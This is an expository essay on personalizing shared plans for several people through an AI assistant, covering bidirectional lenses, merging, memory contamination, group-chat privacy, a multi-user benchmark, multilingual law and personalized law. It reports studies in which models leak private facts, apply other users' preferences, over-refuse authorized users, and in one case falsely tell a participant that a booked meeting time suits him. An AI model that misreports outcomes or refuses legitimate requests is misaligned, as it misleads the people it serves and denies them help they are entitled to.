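Bancilhon and Spyratos set two requirements for any solution. The database must change in a way that produces the view the user asked for, and if the user's edit makes no difference to the view, the database must not change either. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, put similar requirements into a programming tool they named a lens. A lens is a pair of functions. The first, get, produces a view from the file. The second, put, takes an edited view $v$ and the old file $s$ and produces a new file. It needs the old file because the view may leave out information that the new file has to keep. The pair must obey two laws:

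$$\text{put}(\text{get}(s), s) = s$$

$$\text{get}(\text{put}(v, s)) = v$$

Under the first law, if Ana opens her view and saves it without changes, the file stays the same. Under the second, after she saves an edit, her view contains exactly what she typed.

Foster and colleagues illustrate this with an address book that has a phone number and a web address for each person, and a view that shows only the phone numbers. A user changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. Pat's web address was not in the view, so `put` copies it from the old file. Jo has no web address in either place, so `put` fills in a default.

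A language model can easily break the first law. If the assistant translated Ana's whole Portuguese version back into English and saved it, sentences she had never touched could be reworded. Chloe could then lose her careful technical wording just because Ana opened the plan. Translating back only the passages Ana changed is safer.

### A budget that one reader sees only as a total

Even a lens that obeys both laws leaves a lot open. The launch plan has a budget of 10,000 euros, with 5,000 for Ana's press event, 3,000 for Dev's leaflets and 2,000 in reserve. Bruno's short version shows only the total, and he changes it to 9,000. Here are three rules the assistant could follow:

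| Budget in euros | Press event | Leaflets | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Take the cut from the reserve | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cut every line by the same percentage | 4,500 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Take the cut from the press event | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

All three give Bruno the total he typed, as the second law requires, and leave the budget unchanged if he doesn't change the total, as the first law requires. Many other results would satisfy both laws. Even if no line may rise, there are 501,501 ways to take 1,000 euros out of the three lines in whole euros. Bruno's edit gives no reason to prefer any of them, but Ana and Dev will care which one the assistant picks.

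Bancilhon and Spyratos narrowed the options by requiring that a *complement* stay the same when a user edits a view. They define a complement as a second view that, together with the first, contains enough information to reconstruct the whole database. One complement to Bruno's total is the pair of amounts for the event and the leaflets, and keeping those fixed gives the rule that takes the cut from the reserve. Another is each line's percentage of the total, which gives the proportional rule. A complement can also rule out an edit. If Bruno had typed 7,500, the first rule would have made the reserve −500 euros, so the software should refuse the edit.

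A complement is minimal if no smaller one would do. Bancilhon and Spyratos also proved that a view has essentially one minimal complement only if the view shows everything in the database or nothing. For any other view, somebody has to choose the complement. In the launch plan, that choice decides whether Ana or Dev loses money.

*Retentive Lenses* (2020) shows that lenses obeying both laws can still erase important data, because the first law protects hidden data only when the user leaves the whole view unchanged. For example, the assistant could respond to any new total by moving all the money into leaflets, which would be a bad choice but break neither law. *Retentive Lenses* proposes a stronger law that protects the parts of the file that correspond to unchanged parts of the view. This would help with a long document, but not with a total, because a total is a single number and changing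 it leaves no part of the view unchanged.

Changing an edit back can also go wrong. Suppose the assistant takes every cut from the press event and adds every increase to the leaflets. Bruno lowers the total to 9,000, thinks better of it and restores 10,000. His view looks just as it did at the start, but 1,000 euros have moved from Ana to Dev. An optional third law would prevent this by making a second edit completely overwrite the first:

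$$\text{put}(v', \text{put}(v, s)) = \text{put}(v', s)$$

Foster and colleagues do not insist on it, because some of their most useful lenses cannot satisfy it.

The assistant would do better to show Bruno all three lines when he tries to change the total. He might know which one he wants to cut. If he doesn't, he, Ana and Dev have to decide together.

### Two people editing the same fact

So far only one person has been editing. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) studies files with several editable views. One example is a to-do list with a view of all unfinished tasks and another of tasks due today. If a user adds "Buy egg", due today, to the first view, it should also appear in the second. But this breaks the second law for the pair of views, because the view of today's tasks changes even though the user didn't edit it.

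In the simplest case from Matsuda and colleagues, a file contains only the number 5 and appears in two views. Somebody changes the first view to 7, so the views now read 7 and 5. If nobody minds what the second view shows, the software can put 7 in the file and update both views. If a second person wants to keep the 5, no number will satisfy both people. Software that receives only "7 and 5" can't distinguish these situations. The researchers therefore have it record what each user wants to change or keep, and leave everything else open. It can then combine compatible requests and report a failure when requests conflict, instead of silently choosing one.

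The launch date works the same way. If Ana asks for Monday and the others have no preference, the assistant can change the file. But if Chloe has asked for Friday, the assistant can't satisfy both of them, however well it translates each person's version.

### Branches and merges

Programmers often put off such conflicts by working on *branches*, separate copies of the same files. Ana could move the launch to Monday on her branch while Chloe moves it to Friday on hers. But the product will launch only once, so they eventually have to *merge* the branches into one plan and choose a date. The delay can still be useful, because each of them can work out what her date would involve before they discuss it.

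Merging software typically compares both branches with the version they started from. If only one branch has changed a line, the software accepts that change. If both have changed the same line in different ways, it marks a conflict for a person to resolve. The software would therefore flag the disagreement over the date.

*MergirafSemi* (2026) describes two ways that line-based merging software misjudges conflicts. When two programmers add different functions to the same part of a program, the software may report a conflict although the program could contain both. When they change different lines that affect the same element, it may combine the edits without a warning and produce a faulty program. Structured merging tools reduce both errors by working out which lines belong to which element and reporting a conflict only when incompatible changes affect the same element.

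Some conflicts don't show up in the structure either. Suppose the original plan has the launch on Wednesday. Dev adds on his branch that the printer will deliver the leaflets on Tuesday, while Ana moves the launch to Monday on hers. The edits are in different parts of the plan, so they merge without a warning, and the leaflets now arrive the day after the launch. Programmers call this kind of clash between edits that make sense separately a *semantic conflict*. Barbosa, Borba and colleagues (2025) write in *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection* that current merge tools do not detect it.

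Researchers are trying to build tools that detect when merged changes conflict in behaviour. Programmers' intentions are hard to capture exactly, so, as *RefFilter* (2025) explains, researchers look for *interference* instead. Roughly, two sets of changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve behaviour that one branch introduced or that both branches left alone. Checking for interference can flag differences that nobody minds. Barbosa and colleagues tested a more precise analysis of which parts of a program refer to the same data. It greatly reduced false alarms, but it also missed so many more real conflicts that they called the loss prohibitive.

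Software can catch more problems when somebody has written the requirement down. If Ana and Dev each spend 1,500 euros of the 2,000-euro reserve on their own branches, both branches stay within the budget, but the merged plan is 1,000 euros over. A simple check of the total will catch the overspend. A language model that reads the merged plan may also detect the late leaflets without a written rule, but it can't determine from the text whether the group would rather move the launch again or do without leaflets.

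### One user's habits in another user's answers

The colleagues know they are editing a shared plan, but they may not realize that they are also editing the assistant's memory. Many AI assistants store notes or records of past conversations to use later, so when a team shares one assistant, what one person tells it can affect its answers to everyone.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem it calls *unintentional cross-user contamination*. In its opening example, a user asks an assistant to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant answers correctly and stores the explanation. Later, a colleague asks the same question but means the previous calendar year. The assistant applies the stored definition and gives a wrong answer, and the colleague has no way of knowing why.

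The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some redefined a word, some changed how to process results, such as by rounding them, and others set a way of working. The researchers then gave the assistant related tasks from other users, choosing only tasks that it completed correctly without the convention in its memory. In two tests on hospital databases, the assistant kept past questions and the code used to answer them. In a third, on a simulated Slack workspace, it could see everyone's past messages.

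The convention changed the outcome in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% of runs on Slack. In one Slack case, a user had agreed with the assistant that the "general" channel was for official announcements. When another user later asked the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it avoided "general" and used a smaller one.

The experiment shows how contamination arises, and that it can happen without an attacker or a careless user. The percentages don't measure how often it happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and paired them with tasks where those errors could occur. They also used GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best.

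They also had a language model remove personal conventions from each conversation before storing it. On Slack, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, it fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the cleaning removed conventions from the written explanation but not from the stored code. For example, if someone had asked for rounded costs, the assistant could still copy the rounding step from the code.

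Contamination, where one person's preference changes another person's version, undermines individualized versions. If Bruno asks for rounded figures and Chloe's figures then lose their decimals, the assistant has treated his preference as the whole team's.

Keeping all memory separate would prevent this, but each user's assistant would have to learn everything alone. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing methods but not preferences. For example, everyone's assistant might learn to look up the user's naming convention before writing code, while the convention stays in that user's memory. Sharing methods raised the share of correct steps on web tasks by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models, compared with fully separate memories. In another test with one of the models, the benefit disappeared when nearly all users already had experience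 of the same websites.

The researchers also tested a version that showed the assistant other users' preferences, labelled with their owners' names, and told it not to apply them. It sometimes applied them anyway, and in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where it had seen another user's preferences, it broke a requirement because it had used one of them. Yang, Li and colleagues found far higher rates, but the figures measure different things, since Hu and colleagues used ordinary benchmark tasks and counted only failures that they could trace to another user's preference. Their results still suggest that labels alone are not enough, and that it is safer for each assistant to retrieve only its own user's preferences.

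Private facts can also spread through memory. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 workplace scenarios and labelled every fact in them with whether the task required it and who was allowed to know it. In one experiment, each user had a separate agent, an AI program that works on the user's behalf, and the agents could message one another. The researchers then gave each agent a private memory and access to a shared one. Under the strictest privacy instructions, the agents passed on fewer inappropriate facts in their messages (6.4%, down from 9.9%). But the leaks had mostly moved to the shared memory. When the researchers also counted what the agents wrote into memory, the rate at which information reached people who should not have it rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

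Even with more recent models, the lowest failure rate for any combination of model and design was 79.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a separate agent for each user. That figure overstates the privacy problem, because a run also failed if the agents missed a fact that the task required.

### Replies that a whole group can read

When Dev asks the assistant something in private, it can use everything it remembers about him, because only he reads the answer. In a group chat, everyone reads the same reply, so adapting it to Dev also changes what the others read and may reveal things about him.

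Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuPPET* that a group reply is safe only if every private fact in it is suitable for every reader. An assistant that remembers three private facts about Dev and posts to 19 colleagues has $3 \times 19 = 57$ combinations of fact and reader to get right, compared with three in a one-to-one chat.

They tested seven models on 562 invented workplace chats in teams of 20. In each chat, the model replied on behalf of one employee. Its notes on that person mixed sensitive information, such as an illness or immigration status, with things it could properly use, such as a preference for a lighter schedule. The chat ended with a colleague's question that a careless assistant might answer by revealing the sensitive information. Another language model judged whether the reply leaked private information and whether it used the legitimate preferences.

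To measure the effect of the group, the researchers ran the same chats twice, once telling the model that everyone would see its reply and once that only the person asking would. Both versions included a warning not to reveal the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of private replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Four of the five smaller models also leaked more in the group, while the fifth leaked slightly less.

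The main test had no such note, and leaks were more common. The researchers then tried two defences: a strict general instruction to protect privacy, and a procedure in which the model checks step by step what it may share.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful replies | GPT-5.5: leaks | GPT-5.5: useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 75% | 49% | 82% |
| Strict instruction | 9% | 66% | 9% | 66% |
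| Step-by-step check | 18% | 74% | 13% | 72% |

Both defences prevented most of GPT-5.5's leaks but made its replies less useful. The step-by-step check more than halved Gemini's leaks and barely reduced the usefulness of its replies. The exact rates may not hold for real teams, because the chats were synthetic, in English and all set in workplaces, and the judge counted any disclosure of the sensitive information as a leak.

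Only some of the leaks happened because the models had lost track of who was in the chat. Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models separately who was present, who already knew the secret, and whether the rest of the group should hear it. The smaller Llama models often got the first question wrong. In most of the leaks by Gemini and GPT-5.5, the model either misjudged what was suitable for the whole group or leaked despite answering all the questions correctly.

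Better judgement should prevent many of these leaks, but using a memory can still reveal it. If the assistant would have replied differently had it remembered something else about Dev, a colleague who knows how the assistant works can learn something about the memory from the reply. To reveal nothing, the assistant has to post what it would have written without the memory, and then the reply isn't adapted to Dev.

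How much a reply reveals depends on how many memories could explain it. Suppose Dev has a hospital appointment on Friday and Chloe asks the group whether Friday suits everyone. "Dev can't do Friday" could mean a holiday, a school play or a visit to the dentist. The assistant can keep the hospital out of its reply, but it can't use the fact that Dev is busy without revealing it. Gupta and colleagues found that models are poor at separating a fact they need from the private details attached to it. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent with access to all the information passed on 36% of such details, but only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task.

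Adapting a group reply to one person's style can also reveal something private about them. Suppose Ana has told the assistant in private that she finds long texts hard to read. If its group replies become very short whenever she asks the question, her colleagues may guess why, and Chloe loses the detail she wanted. The assistant could instead post a reply of ordinary length in the group and send Ana a short version privately.

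## Decisions that bind everyone

The assistant can send Ana a private reply when a group reply would not suit her, but it cannot give her a private starting time for a call with other people. Suppose the colleagues need to talk to Emil before the launch. Emil is in Berlin, Chloe is in London and Ana is visiting a customer in São Paulo. The assistant books the call for 14:00 London time on a Wednesday in February. Chloe's calendar shows 14:00, Emil's shows 15:00 and Ana's shows 11:00, and all three are right. If $t$ is the moment when the call starts, in London time, and $o_i$ is the time difference between London and person $i$'s location, each person sees

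$$\text{local time}_i = t + o_i.$$

The assistant can use a different $o_i$ for each person, but everyone shares the same $t$. If Ana gets the call moved to 12:00 on her calendar, Emil's entry moves to 16:00.

### One decision and several explanations

The assistant can also explain the time differently to each person. Suppose it chose 14:00 for three reasons: Emil is free only then, the call has to come before Chloe's deadline, and any earlier slot would mean an early start for Ana. It could tell Chloe about the deadline in English and Ana about the early start in Portuguese. Both explanations would be true because both come from the same list of reasons.

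If the assistant tells Ana that it chose the time mainly for her sake and then tells Chloe the same, both might be pleased, but at least one explanation is false. Even a true explanation can mislead if it leaves out the deciding reason. Ana might offer to get up early so that the call can move, not knowing that Emil has no other free time. So every participant needs the deciding reason, even if the rest of the explanation differs. The assistant can tell them that Emil is busy at other times without telling them why.

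A good explanation doesn't change the decision. If the assistant schedules the call for a Wednesday afternoon, when Dev is never free, he will miss it however well the assistant explains the choice.

### How well models serve several users at once

Yang and colleagues, who described how chat software merges several users into one, also built a benchmark for assistants in this position. In Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues have the assistant look for the action

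$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in F} \left[ w_1U_1(a) + \dots + w_NU_N(a) \right].$$

This is the action with the highest weighted sum of the $N$ users' utilities. As in Harsanyi's formula, somebody else has to supply the weights. Each utility $U_i$ accounts for user $i$'s private information and level of authority. The set $F$ contains only the actions that the shared information and a list of rules allow, such as one about who may see a salary.

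In each round, users write to the assistant in private sessions. The assistant reads their messages together with the shared information before it acts and decides what to add to that information. Each user then receives an individual update on the outcome of their own requests and any shared changes they are allowed to see. The call with Emil has the same structure, with individual messages about one common action.

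The benchmark has three tasks, and each fixes the rules in advance:

- *Following instructions.* Between two and ten users give instructions, some of which conflict, and those with higher authority take priority. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog.
- *Controlling access.* The assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database. It has to answer the users on an approved list and refuse everybody else, including people who falsely claim permission.
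- *Scheduling a meeting.* The assistant has to find a time that every required participant can attend. In half of the 216 scenarios, participants give their full availability at the start. In the other half, the assistant has to ask for some of it.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, with another language model playing the users in the second and third tasks. These four had the highest average scores, out of 100:

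| Model | Choosing which instructions to follow | Carrying them out | Refusing unauthorized users | Serving authorized users | Scheduling a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

#### Scheduling

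Scheduling was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 did best, but it still failed to arrange a valid meeting in about one case in five. Its success rate was 85.2% when participants gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they gave only part of it. Most models also succeeded less often and had longer conversations when groups were larger.

In one failure, Rupert, a required participant, told Llama-3-70B that on Wednesday he could attend only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model booked 10:30, announced that everyone had agreed, and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. A friendly, well-phrased individual update can therefore be wrong about the decision it reports.

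A further experiment on four models helps explain the failures. The researchers kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organizer answer for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had full availability. The models evidently had more trouble keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves than finding a slot that fit several calendars.

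The absolute figures depend on the simulated users. When a weaker model played them, success fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but real colleagues may be easier or harder to deal with.

#### Conflicting instructions

Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%.

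Part of the drop may come from harder requests rather than from disagreement. The researchers also gave some models one user's requests at a time, which removed the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 66.5% on requests from the conflicting scenarios, compared with 87.3% on those from the harmonious ones, so the conflicting set seems to have been harder in itself, at least for that model. The other users did affect Qwen3-30B, whose score on the conflicting scenarios rose from 60.2% to 71.2% when it dealt with one user alone.

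Job titles can also affect whose instructions a model follows. In one variation, the researchers gave the most authority to people with junior titles and told the models that authority came from responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while three other models showed no clear change. If Chloe is in charge of the launch but Bruno has the more senior title, a model may give Bruno more weight than the team intended.

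#### Privacy over a long conversation

Privacy usually got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth. This matters when an assistant explains a decision, because people who dislike the decision tend to keep asking. If Chloe asks five times why the call can't be on Thursday, the assistant has to keep Emil's reasons private each time.

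A model can also score well on privacy by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it gave authorized users what they asked for only 60.4% of the time. Caution in a group also doesn't carry over to private conversations. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when authorized users were present, but leaked in 32% of cases when the attacker was the only person talking to it.

#### What a valid meeting leaves open

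Yang and colleagues say they test whether models follow explicit rules. They leave the general problem of combining preferences, with weights that differ between people and tasks, to future work. GLM-5.3's score of 80.1% therefore means it usually found a time that every required person could attend. The score doesn't show whether the model chose fairly among several such times, or whom it would leave out if there were none. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the benchmark's hierarchy as a recommendation. They write that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy, and people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

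A group can agree on a decision that leaves some members dissatisfied. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three language-model agents with different personalities planned a day trip together. They proposed itineraries and voted on them until all three said they were satisfied or time ran out. A separate language-model run then rated each agent's satisfaction from 1 to 10. When the agents wanted similar things, the average rating was 8.93, and 0.7% of agents were rated 4 or below. When at least one had to compromise, the average fell to 7.13 and 11.3% were rated 4 or below, yet 94% of these meetings still ended in consensus.

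In one meeting, the other two travellers repeatedly rejected Elena's proposals. She eventually gave in to end the discussion, and her score for the final itinerary was 3. Simulated travellers are weak evidence about human ones, but the case shows why an assistant shouldn't record only that everybody agreed. When preferences clashed, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first. Kikuta suggests the later speakers had learned from reactions to earlier proposals.

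### Laws written in several languages

Governments issued one decision in several versions long before AI assistants existed. For example, a treaty between two countries often has a text in each country's language. Each reader gets a version they can understand, but both versions are supposed to contain the same obligations.

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out how to interpret treaties authenticated in more than one language. The authenticated texts have equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails. Interpreters start by presuming that the terms mean the same in every text. If a comparison reveals a difference, they apply the usual methods of interpretation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and, where necessary, its drafting history. If the difference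 remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The European Union applies a similar approach on a much larger scale. It has 24 official languages, and the language versions of its laws are equally authentic. The Court of Justice dealt with a divergence between versions in *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), when the Community had only four official languages. The European Commission had allowed member states to sell cheap butter to people on welfare. The German version required buyers to hand over a coupon issued in their name, while under other versions, the coupon only had to refer to the person concerned. Stauder, who received welfare, objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers.

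The Court ruled that the decision had to apply uniformly, so nobody could interpret one language version in isolation. It chose the less demanding reading, which still achieved the decision's purpose, and refused to assume that the Commission meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others. Stauder did not have to give his name, although the version in his own language required it.

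In *EMU Tabac* (1998), the Court held that a language version's weight does not depend on how many people use it. It is hard to know how often versions diverge, because a difference usually reaches a court only when someone has something to gain or lose by it.

A team could copy either method. It could agree in advance that the English launch plan prevails, which would give quick answers but leave Ana and Bruno with the risk of every translation error. Or it could give the Portuguese and English plans equal status and resolve differences by asking what the team intended. That would be fairer to Ana and Bruno, but nobody could rely completely on the version they were reading.

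#### The Treaty of Waitangi

Reconciling two texts is much harder when the parties might never have agreed to a single text. In 1840, representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Crown "sovereignty", but in the Māori text they gave it *kawanatanga*, which scholars usually translate as government or governance. The English text guaranteed Māori the possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text guaranteed *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. More than 500 chiefs signed, nearly all on copies of the Māori text.

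A chief who read or heard the Māori text could believe that Māori would keep their authority, while a British official who read the English text could believe that Māori had given it up. The colleagues who heard "launch" and "release" made a similar mistake, but about a date rather than about who would govern a country. A more accurate translation would have exposed the disagreement, and the chiefs might then have refused to sign.

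New Zealand's Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims against the Crown, and told it to have regard to both the Māori and English texts of the Treaty. In 1987 the Court of Appeal relied on the Treaty's principles rather than choosing between the texts' literal terms, and held that the Crown and Māori must act towards each other reasonably and in good faith. In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government responded that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question. The parties still disagree about the Treaty's purpose, so looking for a shared purpose works less well here than it does for butter coupons.

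### A different law for each person

Multilingual law varies the words but is meant to keep the content the same. In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) propose varying the content too, by replacing uniform rules with commands that differ from person to person. If their proposal works, many decisions that seem to bind everyone in the same way could be split into individual versions.

Under personalized law, lawmakers would first set a goal for each law, such as reducing the cost of accidents. Algorithms would then search large datasets for personal characteristics relevant to that goal and use them to calculate a command for each person. In examples from Ben-Shahar's *What Is Personalized Law?* (2022), dangerous drivers might have to drive more slowly, inexperienced consumers might get longer to cancel a contract, and the legal age for buying alcohol might depend on the risk each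 buyer poses. Ben-Shahar compares this to medicine, which works better when doctors adapt it to the patient.

The most detailed version concerns negligence, the part of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts usually ask how much care a "reasonable person" would have taken. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, would replace this with a "reasonable you" standard, which reflects how much risk an individual creates and how skilfully that individual can reduce it. One of their numerical examples has a risky person and a safe person, who could be two drivers. Each meets the legal standard:

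| Driver and standard | Cost of taking care | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky driver, uniform standard | $16 | $15 | $31 |
| Safe driver, uniform standard | $16 | $5 | $21 |
| Risky driver, personal standard | $26 | $3 | $29 |
| Safe driver, personal standard | $6 | $11 | $17 |

With one driver of each kind, personal standards cut the total cost from $52 to $46. The drivers together spend $32 on care under both systems, so the whole gain comes from less harm to other people. But the risky driver pays $10 more. People near the safe driver also face more expected harm, $11 instead of $5, and they get no compensation, because a driver who meets the standard is not negligent.

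The drivers have separate standards, but nobody can choose them by asking each driver what they would like, because one driver's standard changes the danger to other people. A lawmaker still has to weigh drivers against pedestrians, and in this calculation does so by counting every dollar equally. Ben-Shahar's idea of personalized drug warnings comes much closer to a true split, because a warning that highlights what matters to Ana's health takes nothing away from Bruno.

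#### Coordination

Some rules are useful only because everyone follows the same one. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept this, and Endicott's *Law is Impersonal* quotes their view that it would be "a disaster" to let some people drive on the left while others drive on the right. They also accept that equal participation matters for rights such as voting, even though some people value their vote less than others do. Ben-Shahar's general answer is that personalized law is a poor fit for public and constitutional law, where a right is worth much more to society than to the person who holds it.

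Endicott thinks this concession defeats personalization as a general strategy. A doctor's purpose is to treat one patient, so medicine gains nothing from uniformity except lower costs. Law has to order a whole community, and uniformity is often part of its purpose. Endicott seems right about traffic and voting, but the argument leaves room for personalized fines, warnings and consumer rights, where people need not all do the same thing.

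Uniform decisions also disappoint people more in some cases than in others. *Coordination, Conflict, and the Laws of Time* uses several models from game theory to explain how societies settled their calendars and clocks. One is a pure coordination game, in which people care only about doing the same as everyone else. Choosing a side of the road is roughly like this, so a uniform rule disappoints hardly anyone. Another is the "Battle of the Sexes", in which people want to act together but disagree about what to do. The launch date is an example of this, because Ana and Chloe both need a common date and one of them will be disappointed by it.

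#### Equality

Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that different rules for different people need not violate equality before the law, because identical treatment can itself be unequal. A clumsy person has to make more effort than a skilled one to meet a uniform standard of care. Asking more of the skilled person and less of the clumsy one brings their burdens closer together. They also argue that personalization can reduce crude treatment by group, because an algorithm that uses many characteristics gives little weight to each. For example, two drivers would not get the same standard just because both are 65.

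This is a good answer to the claim that equality requires identical rules, but it is less convincing about the data. Ben-Shahar writes that the law must not classify people as dangerous because of past discrimination against them, but that may be hard to avoid when an algorithm does the classifying. If police stop drivers in one district more often, those drivers will have worse records even if they drive as well as everyone else.

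*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a commentary on the book, objects that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalization weakens legal activism. A majority that has to live under the same harsh rule as a minority has a reason to oppose it. Uniform rules also let people compare their treatment. If Ana's fine is twice Bruno's for the same offence, it looks like a mistake under a uniform law but might be correct under a personalized one. Similarly, the four colleagues could all spot an error in a shared list of decisions because they were all reading the same line.

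#### Predictability

People need to know which rule applies to them, and they need some idea of what others will do. On the first point, Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that personal commands may often be easier to know than uniform ones. A car could display a driver's personal speed limit on its dashboard, whereas under a uniform standard the driver has to guess what a court will consider "reasonable".

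On the second, Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that pedestrians care about danger more than speed. Drivers' speeds would vary more under personal standards, but the danger they pose might vary less. In the example above, the gap in expected harm between the two drivers shrinks from $10 to $8. This reply works only for standards based on risk. They accept that standards based on skill would expose victims to more varied dangers and discourage people from improving, since a more skilful driver would have to meet a higher standard.

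Endicott's deeper worry is that people could know their rule without understanding the reason for it. If a tax office used an algorithm to estimate what each person can afford, the taxpayer would receive an exact figure but no rationale except "the unregulated say-so of the machine". *The death of law?*, which Endicott wrote with Karen Yeung, accepts that some personalization is worth pursuing, but only where it respects people's agency. Ben-Shahar and Porat expect their system to use transparent statistical methods, with people choosing the data and correcting bad results. They also point out that human judges have biases too. Whether this answers the objection depends on how much of the calculation a taxpayer could follow and challenge.

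#### The rule behind the personal rules

Endicott has no objection to one of the book's own examples, in which David gets a parking fine of $97 and a poorer friend gets one of $39. A basic fine with a multiplier of 2.5 for drivers with higher incomes would produce roughly these amounts. In symbols,

$$\text{fine}_i = b \times m(\text{income}_i),$$

where $b$ is the basic fine and $m$ the multiplier. Endicott calls this a better general rule rather than a separate law for each person. David can check his income band and dispute the result if the office has it wrong.

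The fines are individual, but $b$ and $m$ are the same for everybody, and David can't change either for himself alone. An algorithm that used a thousand characteristics instead of one would still be a single formula for every driver. Ben-Shahar and Porat leave it to people to set the goals of such algorithms. If Ana thinks parking fines should deter rich and poor drivers equally, and Bruno thinks they should raise as much money as possible, the city can charge Ana and Bruno different amounts, but it has to choose one goal before it can calculate either fine.

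## When separate versions are possible but the group loses by them

A city has to agree on one goal for its parking fines. Other groups could use separate versions but do better with a common one when people have to rely on one another knowing the same thing, or when part of what they enjoy is having what everyone else has.

### The same message sent privately and publicly

Suppose the launch team's payment page needs a test that works only if all four colleagues take part at once. Each needs three hours to prepare. If everyone turns up prepared, the test saves each colleague four hours of repairs, a net gain of one hour. If anyone is missing, those who prepared lose three hours each. A colleague who doesn't prepare neither gains nor loses.

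The assistant tells each of them privately that the test is on Thursday at 14:00. Each colleague reads such messages in time nine times out of ten. Ana reads hers and assumes, generously, that anyone else who reads it will prepare. The chance that the other three have all read it is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so her expected gain from preparing, in hours, is

$$0.729 \times 1 - 0.271 \times 3 = -0.084.$$

She is better off staying away, and by the same reasoning so are the others. But the chance that all four have read the message is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, so about two-thirds of the time they all know about the test and still don't prepare for it.

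Now suppose the assistant announces the test aloud in a meeting, with all four listening. The words are the same, but Ana can see that the others have heard them. The colleagues could still all stay away if each expected the others to. But if they expect one another to prepare, nobody gains by backing out.

The announcement makes the time of the test common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If $Ep$ means that everyone in the group knows $p$, then $p$ is common knowledge when all of these are true:

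$$Ep,\quad EEp,\quad EEEp,\quad \dots$$

Private messages that all four happen to read make $Ep$ true but not $EEp$. The game theorist Michael Chwe based his book *Rational Ritual* (2001) on this difference. He argued that public ceremonies and popular broadcasts help people coordinate because each person in the audience knows that others are receiving the same message.

#### Why confirmations may not be enough

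*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that, in theory, having people confirm that they have read a private message can fail to fix this problem, even with a long chain of confirmations. In a version of the game based on the launch, Ana and Dev normally do best to prepare for Wednesday, but Friday is better if a rival company is launching on Wednesday. Each gets 1 point if they both prepare for the better day. Whoever prepares for Friday alone loses 2 points, and every other result is worth 0.

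Only Ana finds out about the rival. If there is one, her computer automatically emails Dev's, which confirms, and hers confirms the confirmation, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* starts with a 51% chance of the ordinary case, in which Ana's computer sends nothing and she prepares for Wednesday. The argument then runs as follows:

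1. *Dev has received nothing.* Either there is no rival (probability 0.51) or there is one and the email got lost (0.49 × 0.01). The ordinary case is about 99% likely, so Dev prepares for Wednesday.
2. *Ana's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation.* Either the email got lost (0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and Dev would then prepare for Wednesday. Preparing for Friday would give Ana at best about −0.51 points on average, so she prepares for Wednesday.
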